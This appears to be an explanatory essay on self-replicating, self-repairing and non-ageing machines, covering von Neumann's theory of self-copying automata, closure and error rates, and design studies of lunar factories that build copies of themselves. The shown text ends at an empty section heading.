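# Self-replicating, self-repairing and non-ageing robots, and human dependence on them

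## What it means for a machine to copy itself, repair itself and not age

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine, or a group of machines working together, that can build a working copy of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in the mid-twentieth century that such a machine is logically possible. NASA drew up plans for one on the Moon in a 1980 summer study, and since 2008 hobbyists have owned 3D printers that can print many of their own parts.

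Replicators matter here because of the larger claim that machines might come to build their own successors, replace their own worn parts and improve their own design, and so escape the decline that age brings to people. People would still grow old and need machines, but the machines would no longer need people. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* put this claim into fiction long before engineers took it up. It combines four capacities (copying, repair, improvement and not ageing), and a machine can have any one of them without the others.

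### Copying, and what a machine copies itself from

Researchers who study replicators accept that a machine needs existing material to copy itself. The mathematician John Kemeny remarked in 1955 that if reproduction meant making something out of nothing, human beings would not reproduce either. The copy does not have to be exact. In *RepRap* (2011), which describes the best-known self-copying printer, Jones, Haufe and colleagues use "replication" to mean making a copy that stays within set tolerances and works as well as the original. They argue that perfect copying is physically impossible.

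It is harder to say what the machine may start from. In *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of the NASA study, Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) imagine a row of industrial robots that are complete except that all but the first lack a fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which then works too. This meets the definition of self-copying, though the neighbour was almost complete beforehand. At the other extreme, they imagine a machine that could assemble a copy of itself from a hot gas of mixed atoms. Living things fall between these extremes, and Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that replication is a matter of degree, depending on how much order the machine has to bring to its materials.

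*Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) defines a set of machines as self-replicating if there is some set of resources from which those machines can generate that same set. The resources may not already include the new machine. A robot that only inserts the fuse into an otherwise complete robot still meets this definition, because a robot without a fuse is not yet a working robot and may therefore be among the resources. Saying that a machine "can copy itself" therefore means little without specifying what it starts from, which could be finished sub-assemblies, metal bars and sheets, or ore in the ground. Freitas and Gilbreath arranged their proposed development programme in that order and expected the step to ore to be the hardest.

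The formal definition applies to a set of machines, and no single machine in the set has to be able to copy itself. A lathe cannot make another lathe on its own, but a mine, a smelter, a machine shop, a power plant and the robots that carry things between them might together make a second of each. Freitas and Gilbreath sketched a factory that builds separate copies of itself and another that grows outward from a seed, the smallest initial set of machines from which a replicating factory can grow. The speed of such growth is measured by its doubling time, the time it takes for the number of machines, or their output, to double. Jones and colleagues treat all human engineering as one vast replicator, which copies itself with people's help and to people's benefit. On this view, industry has been replicating for a long time, and the open question is how much of that help it could do without.

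### Closure

Closure is the share of what a replicator needs that it can supply itself. With 100% closure, it collects raw inputs such as ore and sunlight from its surroundings without anyone's help and makes everything else it needs. Those needs include energy and instructions as well as parts and materials, so Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, ask whether a replicator can process all the matter it is made of, generate energy in the right forms and control the whole process. They illustrate incomplete closure with people, who can reproduce but must get vitamin C from food, whereas most other vertebrates make their own. Engineers therefore call the components that a replicator cannot make, and that must be bought in, its "vitamins".

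The RepRap is a table-top printer that melts plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers, and it can print the plastic parts of another RepRap. Jones and colleagues put the self-made share at 48% of the parts, leaving out nuts, bolts and washers. Those fasteners make up 73% of all the parts, so including them lowers the printed share to 13% (48% of the remaining 27%). The project's own website gives 70%. A closure figure depends on whether one counts pieces, weight, price or kinds of part, and is close to useless without its unit. The motors, electronics and steel rods are bought, and a person assembles the machine. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) describes a working second printer built this way from the first one's output. Jones and colleagues report that the parent printed all the plastic parts of the first child machine except a belt tensioner,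 which the child printed for itself in about twenty minutes at Bath University in May 2008.

High closure percentages can also mislead, because the cost of bought-in parts falls steadily as closure rises, but the need for a supplier remains until closure is complete. Freitas and Merkle cite studies of manufacturing in space that found 90 to 96% closure attainable for particular products. Closure of 96% cuts the rocket freight by a factor of 25. But a factory that makes everything except its computer chips will build no working copies once its stock of chips runs out, however small the chips are. Chips are also the part most likely to be missing. Making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment, so a replicator that made its own would first have to be able to copy all that equipment.

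According to Freitas and Merkle, Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit came close to 100% closure for cars. It took in ore, coal, timber and rubber from Ford's own mines, forests and plantations, and turned out finished cars. To be a replicator, though, it would have had to make copies of the complex itself. A better example, which they take from an engineer named Friedman, is all the factories in the United States. He pointed out that, taken together, these can evidently make more factories, since otherwise they would not exist. Critics have objected that this system includes people. Freitas and Merkle reply that a manufacturing economy that produces all its own structure is self-replicating no matter who controls it.

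That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it counts a human-run industry as a replicator, so calling something a replicator does not establish whether machines can do without people. A separate term, self-sufficiency, is needed for the state in which machines could maintain and multiply themselves if no person did any physical or mental work for them. Friedman's factories show that matter and energy closure are possible, but not whether self-sufficiency is. To illustrate control of the process, Freitas and Merkle cite the spread of computer viruses and other self-copying programs. This is also little evidence for self-sufficiency, because a virus copies only its own code, on computers that people built and power.

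### Repair, improvement and ageing

Self-repair means restoring function after damage without human help, by working around the fault, healing the material or replacing the part. The RepRap printer cannot do this. While it still runs it can print a spare bracket, but a person has to notice the crack, take the machine apart and fit the spare. Its design also involved a trade-off between copying and repair. Jones and colleagues bolted the frame together, but note that they could have glued it. Glue would have removed most of the fasteners, and so raised the share of parts that the printer makes, but it would have made broken parts harder to replace.

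Other robots can make small repairs to themselves but cannot copy themselves. *Our future could be full of undying, self-repairing robots* (Roberts, 2023) describes a soft robot from a Belgian laboratory that was stabbed six times in one leg, stopped for a few minutes while its skin closed, and then walked away. It also mentions a Japanese group whose robot tightened one of its own screws with a screwdriver, a technique that works only while nothing critical, such as the robot's arm, has failed. This limit is less serious in a group of robots, because one can work on another.

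Improvement is a change that a machine makes to its own hardware or software so that it does more, or does the same thing better. Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish it from both copying and repair. In their scheme, repair leaves the number, mass and complexity of the machines unchanged, while "evolution" changes the parts or their arrangement. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, distinguish replicators that only copy themselves from those that can also evolve by natural selection. Between the first and second versions of RepRap, the printer's weight fell from 14 kilograms to 7 and the cost of its materials from about €500 to €350. People made those improvements and shared them on internet forums, while the proportion of its parts that the printer made for itself stayed at 48%.

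*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), a theoretical paper about replicators in grid-like computer worlds, distinguishes a replicator's code from its machinery by whether offspring inherit changes to it. They inherit changes to the code but not to the machinery. A better gear must therefore be written into the instructions before the next generation will have it. The next generation also does not inherit a worn gear, which is one reason why copying is relevant to ageing.

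For both machines and people, it is more useful to define ageing by the hazard rate than as getting old. The hazard rate is the chance of failing or dying in the next short period, given survival so far, and something ages if that rate rises with time in use or time lived. A machine with a one-in-ten chance of breaking down for good in any year, whether it is new or fifty years old, does not age. People do age. A person of thirty will very probably live another year, but a person of ninety-five is much less likely to. A non-ageing thing is not immortal and may not even last long. More than half of the machines in this example will be gone within seven years, and only about one in 200 will last fifty years.

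A machine can run for decades without copying or repairing itself if mechanics service it well and replace its worn parts. Long service doesn't prove that it has stopped ageing. A patch that gets an old engine running again leaves the rest of the engine as worn as before, and only failure records can show whether the hazard rate has stayed flat. Roberts says that no engineered product lasts even for hundreds of years, which seems too strong for stone bridges but fair for anything with motors and electronics.

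He puts more hope in colonies of small robots, in which new members replace dead ones. Such a colony can have a flat hazard rate even though every robot in it wears out. Humanity does not age in that sense either, because children replace their parents. A fair comparison is therefore between a robot and a person, or between a population of robots and a population of people. The two populations would still differ in what they pass on. Children do not inherit their parents' memories, but Freitas and Gilbreath point out that a machine could give its offspring its program as it stood at the end of its working life, including everything added since it was built.

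### The argument in numbered form

1. Machines now need people to build, supply and mend them.
2. Copying, repair, improvement and not ageing would each remove part of that need, and machines that had all four in full would have none of it left.
3. People will go on needing machines, and will need them more as they grow old.
4. So dependence would become one-sided: people would need machines, and machines would not need people.

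A machine "needs" people if it would stop running or leave no successor without their work. The word does not imply that the machine wants anything.

Working factories and machines like RepRap are evidence for the first premise, which few would dispute. Jones and colleagues compare the present relation between people and RepRap to that between the bee and the clover. People have the dexterity to assemble the printer, which can make accurate parts without tiring, and in return they get other useful goods that it makes.

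The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Mathematical theory addresses whether machines can copy themselves at all, and design studies examine what copying would require. Failure records show whether hazard rates stay flat with age, and measurements of self-improvement show how much machines already help to improve machines. Economic calculations and expert forecasts address how soon and how fast these changes could happen, but both have to assume much of what the other evidence is meant to establish.

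The four capacities do not matter equally to this premise. A set of machines that could copy itself at 100% closure, faster than its members failed, would survive even if every member aged and none could be repaired. Without closure, repair can continue only until the spare parts run out. The second premise therefore depends mostly on closure, including closure in the planning and control that humans do.

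Studies of people who use machines and records of human illness and death bear on the third premise. The premise contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. People may need machines at every age because they have forgotten how to manage without them. This is deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over or assisted with it. Or people may need machines more in old age because their bodies fail. In that case, other people could also provide the help, and better medicine could reduce the need for it. Freitas and Merkle themselves imagine a medicine that abolishes biological ageing.

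Whether the conclusion follows, and how much it would matter, are philosophical questions. In practice, designers do not always choose to make machines as independent of people as they could be. Jones and colleagues deliberately made their printer dependent on people. They grant that a replicator on another world should be self-reliant, but ask why one on Earth should be, when nearly all living things have abandoned that strategy. Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) argues that even they took self-replication too far, and that trying to print as many parts as possible produced a less robust machine that was awkward to calibrate. Designers have little reason to pursue the last few per cent of closure where good parts are cheap to buy, but they have a strong reason on the Moon, where every bought-in part has to come by rocket.

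## The mathematical theory of machines that build copies of themselves

A lathe is more complicated than the bolts it turns, and a car factory is more complicated than a car. These examples suggest that every machine builds things simpler than itself. If that were always true, each generation of a self-copying machine would be simpler than the last, no set of machines could sustain itself by copying, and the second premise would be false.

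In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave at a symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, von Neumann explained why a machine might be expected to build only machines simpler than itself. To build machine B, machine A must somehow contain a complete description of B and the equipment to interpret the description and carry it out, so A seems to contain everything in B and something more. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. Von Neumann outlined a machine that could build others without the expected loss of complexity.

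Such a machine also has to avoid an infinite regress. If it needs a complete description of itself and carries that description inside it, the description is part of the machine, so the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

### One description, two uses

Von Neumann began with a list of elementary parts, of which he thought about a dozen kinds would be enough. The choice of parts matters. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, quotes his warning from 1949 that parts which can do too much define the problem away, while parts as small as atoms bury it under questions of physics. (The robot that lacks only a fuse is a part of the over-capable kind.) He then imagined a reservoir in which all these parts float in large numbers, and in it a machine with three units:

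- A, the constructor, takes a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
- B, the copier, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- C, the controller, sets the other two to work in the right order.

The constructor, copier and controller together form a machine, D. I(D) is a description of D in some physical form, such as a chain of parts. Inserting I(D) into D produces a machine called E. The controller in E first has the constructor read I(D) and build a second D. It then has the copier duplicate I(D), inserts the duplicate into the new D, and releases the new machine. This machine consists of D and I(D), so it is another E.

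I(D) describes only D, not itself, so no infinite regress arises. The offspring receives its own I(D) because the copier duplicates the description as an object, without interpreting it, as a photocopier duplicates a page. The design isn't circular either, because an engineer could finish D in every detail before writing I(D), and writing it would change nothing in D.

A general constructor receives the description of its product from outside, so the argument that a machine must contain more than it builds fails. The same constructor can build something simple from short instructions and something larger than itself from long ones. Von Neumann took the idea from Alan Turing, who had shown that one computing machine can imitate any other, including larger ones, if it has a description of that machine.

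Now suppose that the instructions describe D together with some other machine F, say a pump. E then builds a copy of itself and a pump in every generation. A change to the description of D will usually end the line, because the offspring will be unable to build. A change to the description of F alters only the pump, and all later generations inherit the new pump because the copier duplicates the altered text as faithfully as it did the original. If the new pump is more elaborate, the offspring is more complicated than its parent. Von Neumann compared the two kinds of change to lethal and non-lethal mutations in genes.

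Von Neumann concluded that complication probably does decline from parent to offspring among simple machines, but that above some minimum level it can hold steady or grow. He had no agreed measure of complication, and he was guessing when he later put the threshold at millions of parts. His scheme also does not make more complex descendants likely. *More Recent Developments*, a survey in the same history that runs to about 2020, reports that artificial evolutionary systems had all settled into a more or less stable state after an initial burst of novelty. An engineer or a program can edit the description on purpose instead of waiting for lucky accidents, but von Neumann's theory does not help them find the right edit.

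A machine could also copy itself by examining its own parts instead of using a stored description. According to *More Recent Developments*, Richard Laing showed in the 1970s that this works in a simple automaton model, and that the offspring can inherit changes their parent acquired during its life. A physical machine that copied itself this way would pass on worn bearings along with any improvements, unless it could distinguish wear from design.

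Living cells turned out to work in much the same way. Von Neumann suggested that I(D) acts as a gene, five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, matches the constructor to ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and build proteins, and the copier to RNA polymerase, which makes RNA copies of DNA. DNA polymerase is the closer match for inheritance, since it duplicates the DNA that a daughter cell receives. Von Neumann thought the likeness was incomplete because he expected natural genes to hold general cues rather than a full description of the organism.

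### Why simple copying was not enough

*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* points out that von Neumann regarded copying alone as trivial, because crystals do it, and that he was looking for copying that allows inherited variation. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, gives an even more trivial case. If every cell in a grid switches to "one" when a neighbour is at "one", a single such cell will fill the grid with copies of itself. Burks, who edited and completed von Neumann's manuscripts, excluded cases like this by requiring that the self-copying machine also be a universal computer, able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

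A machine can copy itself, and even copy information, without being able to build anything else. Smith, Turney and Ewaschuk (2002), in *Self-Replicating Machines in Continuous Space with Virtual Physics*, simulated T-shaped particles drifting in a liquid. A chain of these particles, which can encode any string of bits, attracts loose particles, lines them up into a second chain and pushes it away, but does nothing else. Machines managing without people would need power lines, furnaces and spare parts as well as more machines, so the universal constructor is the more relevant result for them.

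### Floating parts and a grid of cells

Von Neumann planned five models of self-copying. According to Freitas and Merkle, he described the one with floating parts only informally. In Burks's reconstruction, nine kinds of part float in a lake. Four are computing elements, and the other five move parts, cut them apart, join them, recognise them or hold them rigid. The instructions are also made of parts. They are stored in a zigzag chain of girders, where an extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for a one and its absence for a zero.

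The model was difficult to make precise, because its rules would have to cover details such as how an arm finds the girder it is supposed to pick up. Burks thought this was not worth the effort, since the model's movements were too crude to teach anyone mechanics and had little to do with the logic of copying. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested avoiding the problem by dropping movement and using a grid of cells.

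In the resulting model, a cellular automaton, space is an endless sheet of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its current state and those of its four neighbours. A machine is a patch of squares in a particular arrangement. To build another machine, it extends an arm of active squares into blank territory and sends pulses along the arm to set the squares at the tip one by one. The new machine stays inert until the arm sends it a starting pulse, because a half-built machine could interfere with its own construction if it were running. Nothing in the model moves, so a machine shifts an object by making a copy in the new place and erasing the original.

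Von Neumann showed that a universal constructor exists in this grid and that it copies itself when its tape holds its own description. He died in 1957 with the manuscript unfinished, and it was published in 1966. *From Idea to Reality* gives the size of one machine and its tape as roughly 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the time. A somewhat simplified working version first ran in 1995.

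Both models leave out most of what would trouble an engineer.

| | Floating parts | Grid of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Source of parts | An unlimited supply of finished parts drifts past | Any blank cell becomes a part when the right pulses reach it |
| Energy | Free | Free |
| Movement | Assumed, without forces or friction | None |
| Wear and damage | None | None |
| Errors | None, though parts arrive at random | None, since each state fixes the next |

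Later models have filled few of these gaps. Smith and colleagues' simulation includes continuous movement, viscosity and random jostling that can break a chain, but it still starts with a supply of ready-made particles. Lano's design uses five types of block and six types of small machine that sort, copy and build. It runs only in simulation, where blocks are plentiful, gravity is absent and glued joints never break. Lano calls the strength of the joints a critical assumption.

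### What errors do to a line of copies

Suppose that building a copy takes one million steps, that each step independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and that any failure ruins the copy. A build then has one failure on average, and the chance that it has none is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37%.

A population of these machines grows, on average, only if the number of copies each machine attempts before it breaks down for good, multiplied by the success rate, exceeds one. At a success rate of 37%, each machine must attempt more than 2.7 copies. If each attempts two, a thousand machines will have about 46 descendants in the tenth generation. If each attempts three, they will have nearly 2,700. Durability and repair therefore directly affect copying. A machine that needs a year for each attempt must last almost three years just to replace itself.

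A line of machines can die out even if each machine makes more than one working copy on average. If a single founder and all its descendants attempt exactly three copies each, the line still has a 74% chance of dying out, usually because too many of the first few machines' attempts fail by chance. Starting with ten founders reduces that chance to about 5%, which is a reason to include more than the minimum number of machines in a seed.

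The success rate also depends heavily on the number of steps. With five million steps and the same failure rate per step, only 0.7% of copies work, so a machine would have to attempt about 150 on average to produce one that works. Cutting the failure rate per step to a tenth raises the success rate of the million-step build from 37% to 90%.

Checking can achieve nearly as much without better tools. Suppose a machine divides the build into a thousand modules of a thousand steps each, tests every module, and discards the bad ones. About one module in a thousand will be faulty, so the machine has to build 1,001 on average to get a thousand good ones. If joining them takes another thousand steps, the finished copy works 99.9% of the time, or about 99% if the test misses one faulty module in a hundred. A fault caught in testing wastes a thousandth of a machine instead of a whole one. This gain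 requires modules that can be tested separately. Standard parts make that easier, because the same test works for many copies of a part. Buying finished modules would also shorten the build, but only by moving the difficult steps to a supplier.

Von Neumann illustrated redundancy with a computer that makes one error in ten billion operations. On a problem that takes a trillion operations, it will make about a hundred errors, so its answer is worthless. He proposed connecting three such computers, which would compare results after every operation and continue with the majority's value. This system fails only if two of the computers err on the same operation, and the chance of that happening anywhere in the problem is about one in 33 million.

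The calculation assumes that the computers fail independently and that the comparison never fails. Von Neumann knew that checking equipment makes errors too, and that a machine and its checker together make more errors than the machine alone. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958) describes the general problem he went on to study, in which every component gives the wrong output with some small probability and the designer can use as many components as needed. Reliable machines are possible even then, if the components err rarely enough. However, voting works better for reading instructions than for cutting metal, because drilling two holes correctly does not fix a third drilled in the wrong place. A physical machine can carry spare components, but it then has more to build in every copy.

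Errors in copying the description have longer-lasting effects than errors in building, which spoil only one machine, because a machine's descendants inherit its miscopied description. If one in a thousand copies of the description contains a new error, about 37% of lines will still have the original text after a thousand generations. Lines that can no longer build will die out, but lines with minor defects, such as a slightly worse pump, will continue. Designers could limit this drift with little effort by comparing each new description with several older ones.

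At the 1948 lecture the biologist Paul Weiss objected that a machine can correct only the errors its designer foresaw, whereas a nervous system copes with injuries nobody could have predicted. Von Neumann replied that a designer needs to foresee only the kinds of error that might occur. For example, a circuit that tolerates resistors 10% away from their proper value will survive anything that shifts them by less, even if nobody foresaw the cause. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch then asked about computers that could repair themselves after an air raid. Von Neumann had no doubt that they were possible under suitable conditions, but thought the materials were an obstacle because metal doesn't tend to restore itself as injured tissue does.

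### From a proof to a parts list

Von Neumann proved that if parts with the specified behaviour exist and keep arriving, a machine made of them can copy itself. This refutes the objection that offspring must be simpler than their parents, so the claim that machines will always need people must rest on other grounds. But the proof does not show that steel, copper and silicon can meet the condition, or at what cost. It also gives no doubling time, a question closer to von Neumann's separate model of a growing economy. And it assumes that the first machine already exists, so people may still be needed to build it.

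The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse approached the problem from the manufacturing side. *More Recent Developments* recounts that in 1967 he used the word *Rahmen* (frame) for everything that a self-copying system's surroundings must provide, which might include raw materials, energy, information, finished parts and tools. A machine that needs a simpler frame is more independent. Zuse wanted to simplify the frame by standardising parts drastically, so that fewer kinds had to be supplied. He was also willing to leave control of the process outside the machine, though he granted that one might then hesitate to call it self-copying. In von Neumann's models, the machine contains its own control and the surroundings provide finished parts.

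Doing without such parts would require full closure, which the computer scientist Michael Arbib treated as the fixed point problem of components. Adding a machine that winds electric motors removes the need to buy motors, but the winding machine's own spindles and bearings must then be made. Closure is reached only when further equipment adds no new kinds of part. Cells achieve it with proteins in water. A proof that starts with finished parts cannot settle whether it is possible with metal and silicon, or how much equipment it would take, because that depends on what each part requires.

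## Design studies of factories that copy themselves

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team studied what equipment a factory would need to build a second factory out of lunar soil. The team was interested in such a factory because any automated factory on the Moon would eventually use up the minerals around it, fall into disrepair or become obsolete, and NASA would then have to send a construction crew, at great cost and some danger. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a factory that would largely avoid this problem by building its own successors, which engineers on Earth could improve by transmitting new designs.

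### NASA's lunar factory

The factory begins as a seed of 100 tonnes. After landing, mobile robots put up a small solar array and level the ground. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a circular pit around the site and carry the soil to a chemical plant, which uses hydrofluoric acid to separate the elements. A workshop casts these into parts and trims them with lasers. Other robots assemble the parts into machines, which enlarge the factory or go into a new one. A roof of solar cells supplies the electricity.

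The team estimated the mass of each part of the seed:

| Part of the seed | Mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Parts workshop | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Fixed assembly robots, warehouse and transport vehicles | 2.1 to 3.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
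| Total | 63 to 146 |

The team chose the figure of 100 tonnes as a trial value before checking whether the parts would add up to it. It was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, it lay between earlier estimates for other designs, and a former head of NASA had used it in speeches. It also seemed close to the smallest workable size. The acid plant, for example, cannot be much lighter than one tonne, and the design includes two of 1.25 tonnes each.

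The team tentatively considered the design feasible because 100 tonnes falls inside the estimated range. But the bottom of the range is too low. It includes 137 kilograms for the whole parts workshop, while the same list gives 3,000 kilograms for the equipment for making electronics. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, gives 7,000 kilograms for that equipment.

The seed would take one working year to unpack and another to make each copy. In the study's growth table, one working year equals two calendar years, presumably because solar-powered machines stop during the two-week lunar night. If every factory built one copy per working year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, together producing 51,200 tonnes a year.

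Freitas and Gilbreath also give a much higher figure, about a million tonnes a year after the same ten years. This assumes that all existing factories work together on the next one, so that two factories finish it in half a year, three in a third of a year, and so on. By the tenth year, more than 12,000 factories would together build a new one in about 43 minutes, but the robot that makes the casting moulds takes 52 minutes to complete a single cycle. The slower schedule is more believable, though it also assumes that no factory ever breaks down or waits for a part.

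### How much closure the study showed

The team concluded that full closure is possible in principle, but in the near term it might be cheaper to make 90 to 95% of the factory on the Moon and import the rest. The evidence for this differs between materials, parts and control.

For materials, they did a calculation, which Freitas and Zachary (1981) also set out in a separate paper. It gives the number of kilograms of soil that the factory must process to obtain enough of one element for a kilogram of machinery:

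soil needed = (element's share of the machinery) ÷ (its share of the soil × the fraction recovered)

The soil of the lunar plains is 13.2% iron, and the team assumed that the chemical plant recovers 93% of each element. A factory that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. If it were also 1% copper, it would need about 750 kilograms, because copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil. Aluminium is almost 5,000 times as common as copper, and the NASA design uses aluminium wire wrapped in spun basalt.

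A factory containing all 84 elements used in American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of itself, or about 300,000 tonnes per copy. The team estimated that each copy would then take 100 to 1,000 years. Their own design uses 18 elements and needs 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram, or 4,500 tonnes per copy. In both cases, the first 90% of the material takes no more than 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, so most of the digging is for the last 10%. Choosing materials carefully can therefore make full material closure much easier, provided that machines made from the 18 elements work as well as the design requires.

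The case for closure in parts is weaker. Proving it would require listing every part in the factory, down to the screws, springs and gaskets, and showing that the workshop could make enough of each within a year. The team estimated that this would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system, and did not attempt it. They guessed that an average part would weigh 0.1 kilograms, which gives about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds, and argued that casting, laser machining, extrusion and depositing thin metal films could make most of them. Making a million parts in a year would give the casting robot about 30 seconds to prepare the mould for each one. The team thought this feasible because most parts would be simple or would have a ready-made pattern.

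Every machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, so the list of parts grows. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, it ends only if each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind. If a list starts with 1,000 kinds and the average is 0.5, it ends at 2,000. At 0.9 it ends at 10,000, and at 1 or more it never ends. The team did not know the average for a lunar factory.

Friedman's example of American industry suggests that the list ends somewhere. Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, whose work the study draws on, argued the same on the grounds that the world's machines contain a finite number of kinds of part. But the closed set might be as large as world industry, and Freitas and Gilbreath admit that the smallest possible size is unknown. The study's main gap is therefore that it doesn't show a closed set could weigh as little as 100 tonnes.

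The team estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or about 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. Storage was never likely to be the main obstacle. The factory also needs control programs that can diagnose a jammed conveyor or a bad batch of alloy, and the team did not write any. They noted that people on Earth could run the factory by remote control instead, in which case it would still copy its own material structure but would not be self-sufficient.

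### What the last few per cent costs

Suppose a 100-tonne factory reaches 96% closure by mass, so that each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. The 96% is generous, because the studies that found closure that high did not examine whether the production equipment could copy itself. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 copies need about 4,100 tonnes of imports in total. Sending those copies complete would take 102,300 tonnes, but the imports are still 41 times the mass of the original factory, or more than 160 Apollo landings. Half of the imports have to arrive during the last doubling.

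Raising closure to 99.9% would cut the imports for ten doublings to about 100 tonnes, but about five more doublings would bring the total back above 4,000 tonnes. With any closure short of 100%, imports grow as fast as the factories do, and better closure only delays the point when they become too large to supply.

Mass is also a poor measure of how hard the remaining parts are to make. Freitas and Gilbreath list microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as likely imports. These are light but need far more accuracy than the rest of the factory. The plaster moulds in the NASA design produce small parts accurate to about 0.1 millimetres, good enough for a bracket or a gear housing. The balls in a bearing must be round to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, and the smallest features on a modern chip are thousands of times finer than the moulds' accuracy.

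Accuracy can also decline from one generation to the next. The casting robot shapes its moulds from a library of sample parts. If each new factory cast its library from the old one's, and each casting added an error of 0.1 millimetres in a random direction, the typical error would be about 0.3 millimetres after ten generations. If every casting instead shrank by 0.1 millimetres, the error would be 1 millimetre. The factory could avoid this by carving new patterns from stored measurements, just as von Neumann's machine builds from a description instead of from its own body. It would then need instruments at least as accurate as the parts they check, and it would probably have to import them.

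Chips combine all these difficulties. A chip plant has to print patterns on very pure silicon in dust-free rooms, using machines that themselves contain precision optics, motors and chips. The parts of those machines are harder to make than anything the factory could already produce, so the list of missing parts is least likely to stop growing here. Running a chip plant also takes skills that can't be found in a parts list. The NASA appendix on parts left chip-making to a separate paper, so chips, the hardest component to make, appear in the main mass estimate as a single entry of 3,000 kilograms.

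### Starting below full replication

One response is to send less at first and add the difficult industries later. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes landing about 7.7 tonnes of equipment that cannot copy itself: excavators, small chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. To cope with a signal delay of about 2.5 seconds, operators on Earth would work in a simulated copy of the site, and the robots would then imitate their movements.

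The second generation of machines is worse than the first and two and a half times as heavy, because only crude alloys are available to build it. The industry then improves as it did in the Industrial Revolution, but faster, because engineers on Earth already know what to build next. The third generation makes its own circuit boards but still imports the chips. It also makes 80 tonnes of construction equipment, which the fourth generation uses to build dust-free laboratories for the machines that print chips. The fifth generation makes most of its own electronics, and the sixth makes all of them.

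Metzger and colleagues modelled this sequence in a spreadsheet, with two years per generation. When the machines worked as fast as possible, the project needed 41 tonnes from Earth and ended with 40,000 tonnes of equipment on the Moon. At half that rate, it needed 12 tonnes and ended with 156 tonnes. The model also confirms the import problem, because if the lunar industry never makes its own chips, the mass of chips that rockets must deliver grows exponentially and becomes too expensive to launch within a few decades.

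Some other assumptions in the model affect the result just as strongly. The 3D printers on sale at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at the low end of that range a generation could take ten years instead of two. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting the parts in them, which would be faster. Reducing the share of the month with solar power from 70% to 40% cuts growth by more than a factor of ten. Metzger and colleagues also leave out the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators on Earth.

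The plan avoids one difficulty in the NASA design because each factory does not need its own chip plant. One laboratory could supply all the other sites on the Moon, as a few chip plants supply many factories on Earth, but a failure at that laboratory would stop growth everywhere. The model includes chip-making only as a percentage that rises from one generation to the next, so it does not show that robots could build and run the laboratory. Metzger and colleagues justify the rise by predicting that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build chip-printing machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. The claim to full closure depends mostly on this prediction, which the spreadsheet does not test.

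### Designing machines around the rock

Another way to raise closure is to redesign the machines so they can be made from common rock. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, considers what traces an alien self-copying probe might have left near Earth, which requires asking what it could build wherever it landed. He expects rocks around other stars to contain much the same minerals as rocks in our solar system, so a probe that used only common minerals could copy itself in most places.

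This approach can favour machines that engineers on Earth would reject. Ellery argues that spacecraft use solar cells more by historical accident than because they are the most efficient choice. One of his alternatives is to focus sunlight on a thermionic converter, in which a hot metal plate emits electrons and a cooler plate collects them. According to *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021), these converters generally turn only 5 to 10% of the heat into electricity. That loss may be acceptable for a replicator, which can make up for low efficiency by building more mirrors and plates but has no way to make up for a part it cannot build.

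Ellery also suggests that a probe could build nuclear reactors from lunar materials, modelled on Magnox, an early British type with a simple structure. Fuel would be hard to obtain because uranium is scarce. By the NASA study's figures, the soil of the lunar plains contains less than one part per million, so producing a kilogram of uranium would take about 1,300 tonnes of soil, though richer deposits would reduce this.

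Ellery is more optimistic than most about the remaining obstacles, and calls self-replication a near-term capability. He thinks that careful measurement and calibration could keep later generations accurate, and that error-correcting codes could protect their instructions. These are reasonable answers to drift, but a probe would still need precise instruments. Ellery accepts that it would also need artificial intelligence able to act in an unfamiliar physical world, and he considers today's language models poorly suited to that.

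### Keeping the chips or the people

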